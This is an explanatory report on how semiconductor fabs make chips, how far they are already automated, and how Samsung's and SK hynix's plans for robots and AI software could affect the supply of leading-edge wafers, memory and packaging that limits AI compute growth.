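# Automation of semiconductor fabrication and its effect on compute growth

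## How chips are made, and what automating a fab can mean

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of electronic chips on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs. The chips that run AI systems come from a small number of the most advanced fabs, which each take years and tens of billions of dollars to build. Most of what happens to a wafer in a modern fab is already automated. In March 2026, Samsung and SK hynix, two of the largest chipmakers, presented plans for AI software and robots to take over much of the work that people still do there.

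SK hynix plans to add fabs and, at the same time, get more out of the fabs it has (The Korea Times, 2026). Announcing the plan, Doh Seung-yong, who heads digital transformation at the company, said that demand for AI is growing very fast and that chipmaking cannot expand at the same speed because new fabs take a long time to build and bring up to full output. Using AI for the thinking and robots for the manual work could help with both parts of the plan, but the work involved is quite different in each. Following one wafer through the process is the easiest way to see how.

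### From silicon disc to finished chip

A chip is a circuit made of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. A large AI processor contains more than 200 billion of them, too many to assemble one at a time, so chipmakers print them in layers across a whole wafer at once. To make wafers, manufacturers melt purified silicon, form it into a single cylindrical crystal and slice it. According to Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think*, polishing then leaves the surface flat to within a fraction of an atom. Modern wafers are 300 mm across, about the size of an LP record. The industry usually measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers the fab puts into production each month.

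The work happens in a cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of particles, because a single speck can ruin a chip. The strictest class of cleanroom allows at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. People shed particles, so everyone who enters wears a full-body suit.

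Inside the fab, the wafer moves between chipmaking machines, which the industry calls tools. Li (2023) describes the main operations in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another tool spreads a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist, over the film. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in the pattern of one layer of the circuit, using lenses or mirrors to shrink the image. In the most commonly used type of resist, the light makes the exposed parts soluble, and a chemical developer washes them off. An etching tool cuts into the uncovered film with reactive gases or liquid chemicals, while the remaining resist shields the rest. For some layers, another machine fires charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into the silicon to change how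 it conducts electricity.

Cleaning then removes leftover resist and residue, polishing flattens the surface again, and measuring tools check whether the new features are the right size and line up exactly with the layer below. The cycle then starts again with another film. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

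Published counts of the steps vary widely. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* gives hundreds, while a TSMC engineer in Arizona gave a figure of 3,000 to 4,000 in the BBC's *The secretive US factory that lays bare the contradiction*. The difference probably comes partly from what counts as a step and partly from the chip, since the Arizona figure is for an advanced one. Estimates of the cycle time, which is the time from start to finish, agree more closely. IEEE gives two to four months from wafer start to finished chip, and SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about three months in the fab and its 3-nanometre successor at longer. The nanometre figures are names for successive generations of manufacturing process and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The most advanced processes in volume production are called the leading edge. Most AI processors are made with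 these processes, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process joined them in 2025.

With so many steps, very small error rates matter. Suppose a chip has to survive 3,000 steps, and each step, independently of the others, leaves it unharmed 99.99% of the time. Then 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times gives the share of chips that work, about 74%. If each step were 99.9% reliable instead, only 5% would work. That share is the yield, and it enters directly into a fab's output:

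good chips per month = wafer starts per month × chips per wafer × yield

A hypothetical fab that started 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each and a yield of 74%, would produce 444,000 working processors a month. This output does not depend on cycle time. If each wafer took three months, the fab would have 30,000 wafers in progress at any moment but would still finish 10,000 a month. Cycle time does affect how quickly engineers can improve the process, because after changing an early step they may wait weeks or months to learn whether the finished chips are better.

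Once the last layer is complete, the fab tests the chips on the wafer, and a diamond saw cuts them apart. An ordinary chip then goes onto a small base that connects it to a circuit board. An AI processor needs more than this because it has to exchange data with its memory very quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two processor chips, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Eight stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit right beside them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly* explains how TSMC joins these parts into one unit with its CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) technique. This kind of work is called advanced packaging.

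A finished AI processor depends on at least two streams of wafers, one for processors and one for memory, and on a packaging plant that can join the resulting chips. Extra processor wafers are therefore of little use without matching memory and packaging capacity. The plants may also be far apart. When TSMC made its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in late 2025, the chips still had to travel to Taiwan for completion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*).

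### Who does what

Nvidia designs AI processors but owns no fabs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. It is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design, and the BBC puts its share of the world's advanced chips at 90%. Intel and Samsung both design and make chips. Samsung also makes memory, and it produces nearly all of the world's HBM together with SK hynix, another South Korean company, and Micron, an American one. ASML sells lithography machines to these manufacturers, and companies such as Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, supply much of the other equipment.

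This division of labour limits what any one company can automate. TSMC can change how its own fabs run, but it has much less say over how ASML assembles a lithography machine or how ASML's suppliers make the mirrors for it.

### Four kinds of work to automate

Someone who talks of automating chip production may have any of these in mind:

1. moving wafers between tools and processing them inside the tools;
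2. deciding which wafers go to which tool, when, and with which settings;
3. maintaining the tools and installing new ones;
4. building the fabs, and building the tools that go into them.

Chipmakers have largely finished automating the movement and processing of wafers. The wafers travel in sealed pods that hold up to 25 each and hang from tracks under the ceiling. Intel had such tracks in all six of its fabs some years ago. TSMC's Arizona fab has around 700 pods in circulation and a workforce of about 3,000, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), and TSMC has extended automatic transport to its packaging plants as well. Of two accounts of press visits to Intel's Arizona site, Jon Peddie Research's *Outside the beast* recalls very few people, in a building that almost seemed to run itself, while TechFinitive's *Inside Intel's Fab 52 and the Intel 18A process* mentions numerous engineers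 in protective suits. Both describe machines doing the manufacturing, and TechFinitive adds that the engineers were there to keep the machines running day and night.

Some gaps in automated wafer transport remain, mostly in older buildings. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, an engineer at the American foundry GlobalFoundries says that new fabs are designed with automation from the start, and that mobile robots can extend the useful life of existing ones. But the leading-edge fabs that make AI processors have little left to gain from moving wafers by machine instead of by hand. The argument over automation and chip supply is therefore about decisions, maintenance and construction.

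Decisions are harder to automate than transport because wafers compete for tools. A wafer returns repeatedly to the same types of tool as its layers build up, so a lithography machine may have a queue of wafers at different stages. Dispatching software has to choose which to process next, and a poor choice can leave an expensive tool idle at a later step. Tools also drift, so engineers or software must constantly check measurements and adjust exposure, temperature or gas flow to correct for it.

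Chipmakers have long used software with fixed rules for much of this. More recently they have added software that learns from the fab's data, which TSMC describes as a change from the "automated fab" to the "intelligent fab". In its annual report for 2025, the company lists AI in dispatching, process control, fault detection and defect inspection. Doh's reason for going further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, is that fixed rules and human experience can no longer balance quality, cost and speed well enough as memory products become more complex and customised. Still, Doh describes the AI as an aid to decisions, built on the judgement of the company's engineers, and TSMC writes of making its employees more capable. Both descriptions are consistent with people still making many of the important choices.

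Most of the remaining handwork is in maintenance. Tools need regular inspection, new parts and recalibration, and a worn or badly fitted part can spoil wafers before anyone notices. Shim, writing for the industry association SEMI in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, says this preventive maintenance still relies heavily on people, who may contaminate the equipment. By SEMI's count, more than 97% of the logistics for tool components is unsuitable for robots. Shim blames a lack of standards rather than a lack of technology. Toolmakers use different data formats and do not design their machines for robots to open. SEMI writes standards, so this diagnosis deserves a little caution, but it seems clear that maintenance is still largely manual. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes automated maintenance as confined to isolated pilot projects.

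In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that technicians can use for three maintenance tasks on Lam's tools. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* reports that it does one of these tasks, fitting replacement parts, more than twice as accurately as a person. A robot that handles three tasks on one company's equipment is still far from being able to maintain the hundreds of different tools in a fab.

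Installing tools calls for similar skills. Once a new fab's building and utilities are ready, the chipmaker checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, then moves the tools in. Most tools take between hours and days to install and tune, but advanced lithography machines take much longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* reports that getting even the first group of tools to work takes months. The fab then enters the ramp, when it climbs to full output and good yield. Robots might speed up fitting and connecting the tools, but much of the ramp is spent running wafers and finding out what went wrong with them, and the cycle time limits how fast that can happen.

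Most of the work of building fabs and their tools happens outside any working fab. Construction crews put up the shell and install the systems for power, water, gases and air. ASML assembles its lithography machines in its own cleanrooms in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Germany. Automating this work would require robots on building sites and in the workshops of many suppliers. The methods that suit a fab, where the same motions recur millions of times, only partly apply there.

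In terms of the formula above, better decisions can raise the yield and get more wafers through the same tools. Better maintenance gives each tool more working hours. Neither the yield nor the share of time a tool runs can exceed 100%, so growth beyond those limits has to come from more tools and more fabs to put them in, or from better chip designs and manufacturing processes.

An "autonomous fab", a phrase both Korean companies use, is a fab in which software makes the operating decisions and machines do the physical work, including maintenance. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* describes Samsung's version, in which AI software diagnoses a faulty tool, a wheeled robot brings the parts and a humanoid robot inspects the machine. The robots appeared in a video of the company's plans, not on a working production line. Even if Samsung gets all of it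 to work, someone would still have to build the next fab and wait for its lithography machines.

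## How the growth of AI compute depends on chip factories

Changes in how fabs run matter for AI because they change how much computing capacity, or compute, the world adds each year. Four numbers multiplied together give that amount:

compute added in a year = leading-edge wafers produced × AI's share of those wafers × good chips per wafer × performance per chip

The stock of compute is everything added so far, less whatever owners have retired:

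stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + compute added − compute retired

Since the first formula is a product, the growth factors of its terms multiply. Suppose fabs produce 14% more wafers and AI's share of them rises from 10% to 15%. AI then gets 1.14 × 1.5 = 1.71 times as many wafers. If yield also improves by 5% and each chip is 20% faster, the compute added is 1.71 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 2.15 times the previous year's.

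Automation mainly affects the number of wafers produced and the yield. AI's share of the wafers depends on who buys them. Performance per chip depends mostly on chip designers and new generations of manufacturing process.

### How fast compute and capacity are growing

Most public estimates of AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 processors, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenue and analysts' reports, and the top of most of its 90% ranges is about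 twice the bottom.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total tripled during 2025, and the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Not all of this compute was in use by the end of the year. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

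In the newest growth estimate, from October 2026, Juniewicz and You find that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*). The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this second slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

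Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year, published in January 2026, covers growth in the stock since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of the additions. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from about 13 million H100-equivalents to 33 million, the stock would grow 2.7-fold, from 20 million to 53 million. If additions grew 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock would grow 2.6-fold that year.

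Epoch leaves retirements out of these numbers, but they have had little effect so far. Scrapping every chip in its sales table for 2022 and 2023, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total, would have removed only 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips. In *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*, a March 2026 interview, the founder of SemiAnalysis describes AI companies renting H100s for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Retirements would matter much more if additions stopped growing. If chips lasted five years, the stock would then level off after five years.

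Leading-edge capacity grows far more slowly than compute. SEMI (2025) forecast that world capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year. If wafers grow at that rate and the compute added grows 2.5-fold a year, the other three terms in the formula must together contribute a factor of 2.2 a year.

The 14% may now be too low, because chipmakers have raised their spending since SEMI made the forecast. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected them to spend $133 billion that year on equipment for 300 mm fabs. By the third quarter, SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) had raised this forecast to $149 billion, 31% more than in 2025. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) also raised its 2027 capacity forecast for logic chips, which compute rather than store data.

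Even so, the third-quarter outlook projects that total 300 mm capacity will grow by only 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. The main reason is that equipment spending pays for additions to capacity, so an industry that normally adds 7% a year would add about 9% if it spent 31% more and prices stayed the same. But advanced tools are getting more expensive, and some of the equipment paid for in 2026 will not produce wafers until later.

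### AI's share of chips, memory and packaging

So far AI has made up much of the difference by taking a larger share of the supply chain's output. How much further that share can grow depends on the component. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers (those made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives revised figures of 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic wafers.

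To estimate demand, Epoch starts from chip sales and works backwards. It assumes that a processor wafer is finished about ten weeks before the sale of the AI chip, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. It then adds chips that companies made but did not sell. In 2025, for example, US export restrictions forced Nvidia to write off $1.9 billion of H20 chips built for China. Dividing that by the production cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which had used wafers, memory and packaging without appearing in sales. The next step turns chips into wafers:

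logic wafers used = AI chips made ÷ (chips per wafer × chip yield × packaging yield)

Packaging yield belongs in this formula because a failed packaging step ruins the processor inside.

Epoch's estimate of supply starts from TSMC's published revenue for each process. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced capacity, the world total is about 445,000. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates. For HBM, it uses the dollar value of the market, which Micron put at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

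Several of these inputs are weak. Epoch assumes one fixed price per process, and if TSMC charges more, it made fewer wafers than Epoch estimates and AI's share was higher. SemiAnalysis's count of 3-nanometre wafers is somewhat lower than Epoch's in every quarter of 2025. Epoch also has no inventory data for Google or Amazon and leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. It counts only AI processors, although AI data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, many of which come from the same fabs. All of these make the estimate of AI's share of logic wafers too low, but only a very large error would close the gap between 12% and 90%. Where outside estimates exist, they are fairly close to Epoch's. For packaging wafers, JP Morgan estimates 192,000 for Nvidia in 2024, compared with Epoch's 187,000, and 96,000 for Google's partner Broadcom in 2025, compared with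 Epoch's 81,000 for Google.

The figures for 2024 are less consistent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a logic share of about 11% for both 2024 and 2025, while the methodology shows a rise from 7.1% to 10%. A rise fits better with Epoch's estimate that the four designers' spending on logic wafers grew from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion, since total production grew much less.

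With the methodology's figures, it is possible to split the growth between 2024 and 2025 into its sources:

- Worldwide production of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose from about 2.5 million to 3.8 million, a factor of 1.5.
- AI's share rose from 7.1% to 10%, a factor of 1.4.
- AI therefore used about 2.2 times as many wafers.
- The compute added grew by a factor of 2.7, which leaves about 1.25 for yield and chip design together.

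This estimate is rough. Some of the wafers went into chips that Nvidia had not yet sold, so the real gain per wafer was probably more than 25%. Production also grew much faster than SEMI's 15% for capacity in the same year, but the two measures differ. SEMI includes 7-nanometre lines and counts what fabs could produce, while Epoch counts what they shipped, and TSMC was still filling its 3-nanometre lines at the time. Still, most of the growth seems to have come from using more silicon. This is easy to miss when comparing AI processors, since Nvidia's Blackwell owes part of its lead over the H100 to having two processor chips instead of one.

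### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the leading-edge logic wafers that AI does not. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. AI compute can therefore grow without new fabs if AI chip designers can get wafers that would otherwise go to these products.

AI chip designers can usually afford to pay more for wafers. Logic wafers made up only $7.0 billion of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025. If TSMC had doubled its wafer prices, their component costs would have risen by about 13%, and those costs are a small part of what customers pay for an AI processor. Epoch estimates that an H200, the H100's successor, costs about $3,500 to produce, and it assumes a price of around $25,000 for chips of this family in its sales data.

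According to Patel, TSMC has kept its prices steady rather than sell wafers to the highest bidder, and it prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, whose demand it considers more stable. Nvidia got its large allocation by ordering early. When Google asked for more capacity late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. TSMC does shift wafers to AI chips, but this can take a year or more.

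The bigger problem is that a share cannot rise forever. Suppose AI starts with 12% of leading-edge wafers and doubles its use every year, while total production grows by 14%. The share then grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.14 = 1.75 a year:

| Year | All leading-edge wafers (start = 100) | Wafers AI would need | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 | 114 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | 130 | 48 | 37% |
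| 3 | 148 | 96 | 65% |
| 4 | 169 | 192 | 114% |

In the fourth year (2029, counting from 2025), AI would need more wafers than exist. The limit would come sooner in practice, because people will still want phones, which also use wafers, and AI data centres need other chips from the same fabs.

After that, AI's wafers can grow only as fast as total production. If improvements in chip design and yield together keep raising compute per wafer by 25% a year, growth in the compute added each year would slow from 2.5-fold (2 × 1.25) to about 1.4-fold (1.14 × 1.25) a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about two years.

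The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what automation could do. If every leading-edge fab made a one-time 20% gain in output, AI would reach the limit about four months later. If automation instead raised capacity growth from 14% to 25% a year and kept it there, AI's share of wafers would pass 100% in the fifth year instead of the fourth. Both delays are modest, but once AI has most of the wafers, almost all new capacity goes into AI compute, so faster fab construction would matter much more in the 2030s than it does now.

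Patel thinks the limit is much closer than 2029. He said in March 2026 that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs, and that Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. This is hard to reconcile with AI's 10 to 12% share of logic wafers in 2025, but it is more plausible for the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses. By Patel's figures, enough Rubin chips for one gigawatt of data centres take about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. Twenty gigawatts, roughly what he expected the United States to add in 2026, would take 1.1 million if Rubin supplied all of it. That is more than three-quarters of the 3-nanometre wafers that Epoch estimates the world produced in 2025. Apple's move to 2 nanometres frees some of that capacity, but AI could still run short of 3-nanometre wafers while using less than a third of all leading-edge wafers.

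### How the shortage has moved

The output of AI processors depends on whichever of logic chips, memory and packaging is scarcest. The scarcest of the three has changed several times since 2024.

Packaging was the first bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to around 85%, even though they were making more chips, because TSMC had expanded capacity so quickly. Epoch warns in *AI Chip Components* that the quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, but the easing matches industry reports from the time.

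Analysts estimate that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging capacity could grow nearly fivefold in two years, which leading-edge fabs could not have done, partly because packaging is a much simpler process. The wires that join the processor to its memory are far coarser than the transistors in either, so the work takes fewer steps and no EUV machines. TSMC also started from a small base. By these estimates it added about 32,000 packaging wafers a month during 2025, while SEMI forecast that the world's leading-edge fabs would add 132,000 wafers a month that year, increasing their capacity by only 15%. Packaging growth also slows as the base gets larger. The estimate for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, an increase of about 40%.

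As packaging eased, memory became scarce. The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the increase came because Chinese companies stopped buying HBM heavily when US export controls took effect at the end of 2024. The rest came because newer AI chips use more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while its B300 has 288. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

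All three HBM manufacturers had sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines to go in them. This is better evidence of a shortage than AI chip designers' very high share of HBM purchases, since hardly anyone else buys HBM. The high share does mean that AI chip designers can gain almost no supply by taking it from other kinds of buyers.

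Patel says the bottleneck for part of this period was instead electric power and data centres. Both accounts can be true, because a memory shortage limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, while a lack of power or buildings leaves finished chips unused. He thinks a power shortage is quicker to fix, because a data centre takes less than a year to build and Amazon has built one in eight months. By March 2026 he thought the main constraint was again chips, particularly memory, logic wafers and the fabs themselves.

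More tools need more cleanroom space, and a new fab takes two to three years to build, so higher spending has not ended the memory shortage. In *AI-driven Demand for HBM, DDR5 and Data Storage Lifts Memory Investment Outlook* (2026), SEMI expects manufacturers to spend 29% more on memory equipment in 2026, but expects capacity to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month that year to 4.2 million in 2027. Some of the spending goes into converting existing lines to newer kinds of memory, which SEMI says limits effective capacity.

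In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and leading-edge logic to become a more serious problem over the next few years. AI chip production was still growing fast that autumn. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled. Nvidia had also begun to ship Rubin, which adds to the demand for 3-nanometre wafers. Patel expects the number of EUV machines ASML can build to be the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029.

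## What is already automated in a fab and what robots could take over

While new EUV machines and cleanrooms are scarce, chipmakers can process more wafers by keeping their existing tools running more of the time. Robots could help, mostly with maintenance, since machines already handle the wafers.

### How wafers move without people

Wafers spend nearly all their time in a modern fab either inside a tool or inside a sealed pod, which the industry calls a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). A trip from one tool to the next works like this:

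1. A tool finishes a pod of wafers and reports this to the manufacturing execution system, the software that keeps track of every wafer and its next step.
2. Dispatching software picks the next tool, or sends the pod to a storage shelf if all the suitable tools are busy.
3. A vehicle on the ceiling track stops above the pod, lowers a gripper on belts, lifts the pod and carries it away.
4. The vehicle lowers the pod onto the load port, a shelf on the front of the next tool. The port clamps the pod and opens its door into a small enclosure of extra-clean air.
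5. A robot arm inside the tool takes out the wafers, moves them through the processing chambers and puts them back in a pod.

Nobody touches the wafers at any point, and they have very little contact with the air that people in the cleanroom breathe.

Some older fabs have ceilings too low for overhead tracks. A manager at the robot maker Kuka told Semiconductor Engineering that mobile robots could carry wafer boxes between tools in these fabs. An engineer at the packaging company Amkor said the building requirements for mobile robots include robot lifts and openings between floors.

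### The work people still do

Maintaining tools, supplying parts and looking after the building's systems still take people, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. In more detail, the remaining work includes:

- planned maintenance, and repairs when a tool breaks down
- bringing spare parts and some chemicals to the tools
- cleaning the inside of processing chambers
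- checking the pumps, pipes and gas lines that serve the tools
- installing new tools and moving old ones.

Maintenance keeps a tool out of production for much longer than the manual work takes. In an etching tool, for example, the gases slowly wear away the parts around the wafer and leave a polymer film on the chamber walls. At regular intervals, a technician stops production, flushes out the toxic gases, lets air into the vacuum chamber and opens it. The technician then cleans the walls, replaces the worn parts and tightens the bolts that seal the chamber. After pumps remove the air, the technician checks for leaks and runs test wafers. The tool returns to production only when measurements of those wafers are within specification. A robot that cleans and replaces parts faster would not shorten the pumping and testing.

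Maintenance procedures also differ between companies. The SEMI white paper on maintenance found that toolmakers, chipmakers and contractors each have their own, and that workers record many jobs by hand, according to 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*. A robot programmed for one company's version of a job may therefore not work for another's.

### What more machine time is worth

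Availability is the share of time in which a tool is able to process wafers. It enters a tool's output directly:

wafers processed per month = hours in the month × availability × wafers per hour

Suppose a tool can process 100 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. In a 730-hour month, it processes 65,700 wafers. At 95% availability, it processes 69,350, which is 5.6% more. If this type of tool is the fab's bottleneck, the fab's output also rises by 5.6%.

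Chipmakers seldom publish the availability of their tools, so the 90% is only an illustration. The starting point matters a great deal, as the effect of halving the lost time shows:

| Availability before | Availability after | Hours lost per month | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 146 → 73 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 73 → 37 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 37 → 18 | 2.6% |

The fab gets the full gain only if every other type of tool can keep up. If the next most heavily used type has 3% spare capacity, output rises by only 3% and that type becomes the new limit. Better maintenance of tools that already wait for wafers does not add fab capacity, although it may still improve yield.

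A 5.6% gain would equal about five months of growth at the 14% a year that SEMI forecast for leading-edge capacity. That would help in a shortage, but a fab can make this gain only once. Even perfect availability would add just 11% to the output of a fab that starts at 90% availability.

### What robots have done so far

When Lam Research launched its maintenance robot, Dextro, it said several advanced fabs were already using it. A technician docks Dextro's cart at an etching tool and then operates the robot's arm remotely (Oitzman, 2024, *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*). Dextro fits replacement parts, tightens the bolts that seal the chamber, and cleans polymer off the chamber walls. People who do this cleaning by hand have to wear heavy breathing equipment.

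According to Lam, one job takes Dextro up to 30 minutes, including docking, and takes a person two to four times as long. One robot can look after up to 100 chambers if each needs a visit once a month. It would then do 50 hours of work a month in place of 100 to 200 hours of manual work. This saves a lot of labour but very little machine time. Each chamber gains 30 to 90 minutes a month, or at most 0.2% of the time, while raising its availability from 90% to 95% would require about 37 more hours of uptime a month.

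Avoiding mistakes could save about as much time as the robot's extra speed. Lam puts the error rate for tightening the bolts by hand at up to 5%. If 5% of monthly jobs went wrong, and each mistake stopped the tool for a day, a robot that made no mistakes would save another 1.2 hours a month on average. Dextro can also clean the walls without anyone taking the lower chamber apart, which may save more time. Neither Lam nor a Samsung manager who praised the robot at its launch gave a figure for that saving or for the overall gain in availability.

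Inspection robots have a longer record. GlobalFoundries has used Spot, a four-legged robot, at its Vermont fab for more than four years, and it recently put two more to work in Singapore. Boston Dynamics (2026), which makes Spot, reports that the Singapore pair carried out more than 90,000 inspections between April and mid-November, or roughly 200 per robot per day, and completed 99% of their missions. GlobalFoundries' manufacturing chief says the data helps the company predict faults and prevent stoppages, but neither company has published how many stoppages this has prevented.

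The Singapore robots work in the sub-fab, the area below the cleanroom that holds pumps and other supporting equipment. They read gauges and look for leaks, so a failed round does little harm and the robot can repeat it. Their success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot would work inside a chamber. GlobalFoundries also makes no leading-edge chips, but the pumps under a leading-edge fab need much the same inspections.

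Samsung has reported much bigger changes on packaging lines it converted to run without people. The number of production staff fell by about 85%, equipment breakdowns fell by nearly 90%, and overall efficiency more than doubled, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026). These are the company's own figures and cover only the converted lines, a small part of its operations. Wafer processing would probably gain less because it was already more automated. If breakdowns caused half of a wafer fab's 10% lost time, cutting them by 90% would raise availability from 90% to 94.5% and output by 5%.

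SK hynix's results are harder to translate into output. In a talk in March 2026, the company's Doh Seung-yong said that AI had cut the handling time for tasks such as maintenance and defect analysis by more than half (ZDNet Korea, 2026). If this halved the time that tools stood idle, it would be the step from 90% to 95% in the table. But Doh credited software that uses engineers' knowledge to support decisions, so the time was probably saved in diagnosing faults and deciding what to do, and the physical repair may take as long as before.

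SK hynix also uses robots alongside workers to move heavy objects and handle toxic substances. The company says in 동아일보's *AI 데이터로 중무장하는 SK* (2026) that accidents of the kinds these robots were meant to prevent have fallen by 75%. That is a good reason to buy the robots even if they don't increase the fab's output.

### What chipmakers plan

SK hynix aims to have an autonomous fab by 2030. The plan combines decision-making software, robots and a digital twin, which is a simulation of the fab in which engineers can test changes without stopping production. Doh expects smarter transport and mobile robots to reduce the stock of spare parts by about 30%, though this is still a forecast, unlike the shorter handling times.

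SK hynix is building a fab in Yongin, south of Seoul, that it plans to open in 2027 as its first fully autonomous fab, with AI running every operation without human intervention. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it will be about six times the size of the company's new M15X fab in Cheongju. In SK hynix's present fabs, AI does little more than optimise processes that were already automated, so full autonomy on opening day would be a very big step. The 2030 date for the wider plan suggests that only some of Yongin's operations will be autonomous when it opens.

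Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, cites ETNews as reporting that Samsung aims for complete automation by the end of the decade. In its own announcement, quoted in Verdict's *Samsung consolidates robotics into new Seoul-based division*, Samsung promises "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 at all its manufacturing sites, including those that make no chips. Such factories could still employ thousands of people.

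Part of Samsung's programme deals with maintenance without using robots. Samsung used to keep even error codes inside the fab for security, so when a tool failed, the supplier often had to send someone to look at it. In June 2026 Samsung opened a data-sharing platform that lets about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, diagnose faults remotely. This could save a lot of machine time if tools often stand idle until a specialist arrives.

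Samsung's work on fab robots is at an early stage. On 1 September 2026 its chip division made its task force on fab robots a permanent team, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team will probably start with maintenance robots, and industry officials named Dextro as an example of what it might develop. For now it is collecting data and planning the robots' routes and how to store parts for them. According to a report in late November, a robotics team in the same division plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. This may be the same team under another name.

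If Samsung keeps to that timetable, it will have about two years to go from its first maintenance robots to fabs without people. Reports on the plan do not yet include the data needed to judge whether this is realistic. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) points out that they give no time per task, no count of how often people have to step in, and no comparison of humanoid robots with the equipment that already does the same jobs. GlobalFoundries may produce some of this evidence when it starts testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027, initially to find out which tasks suit it.

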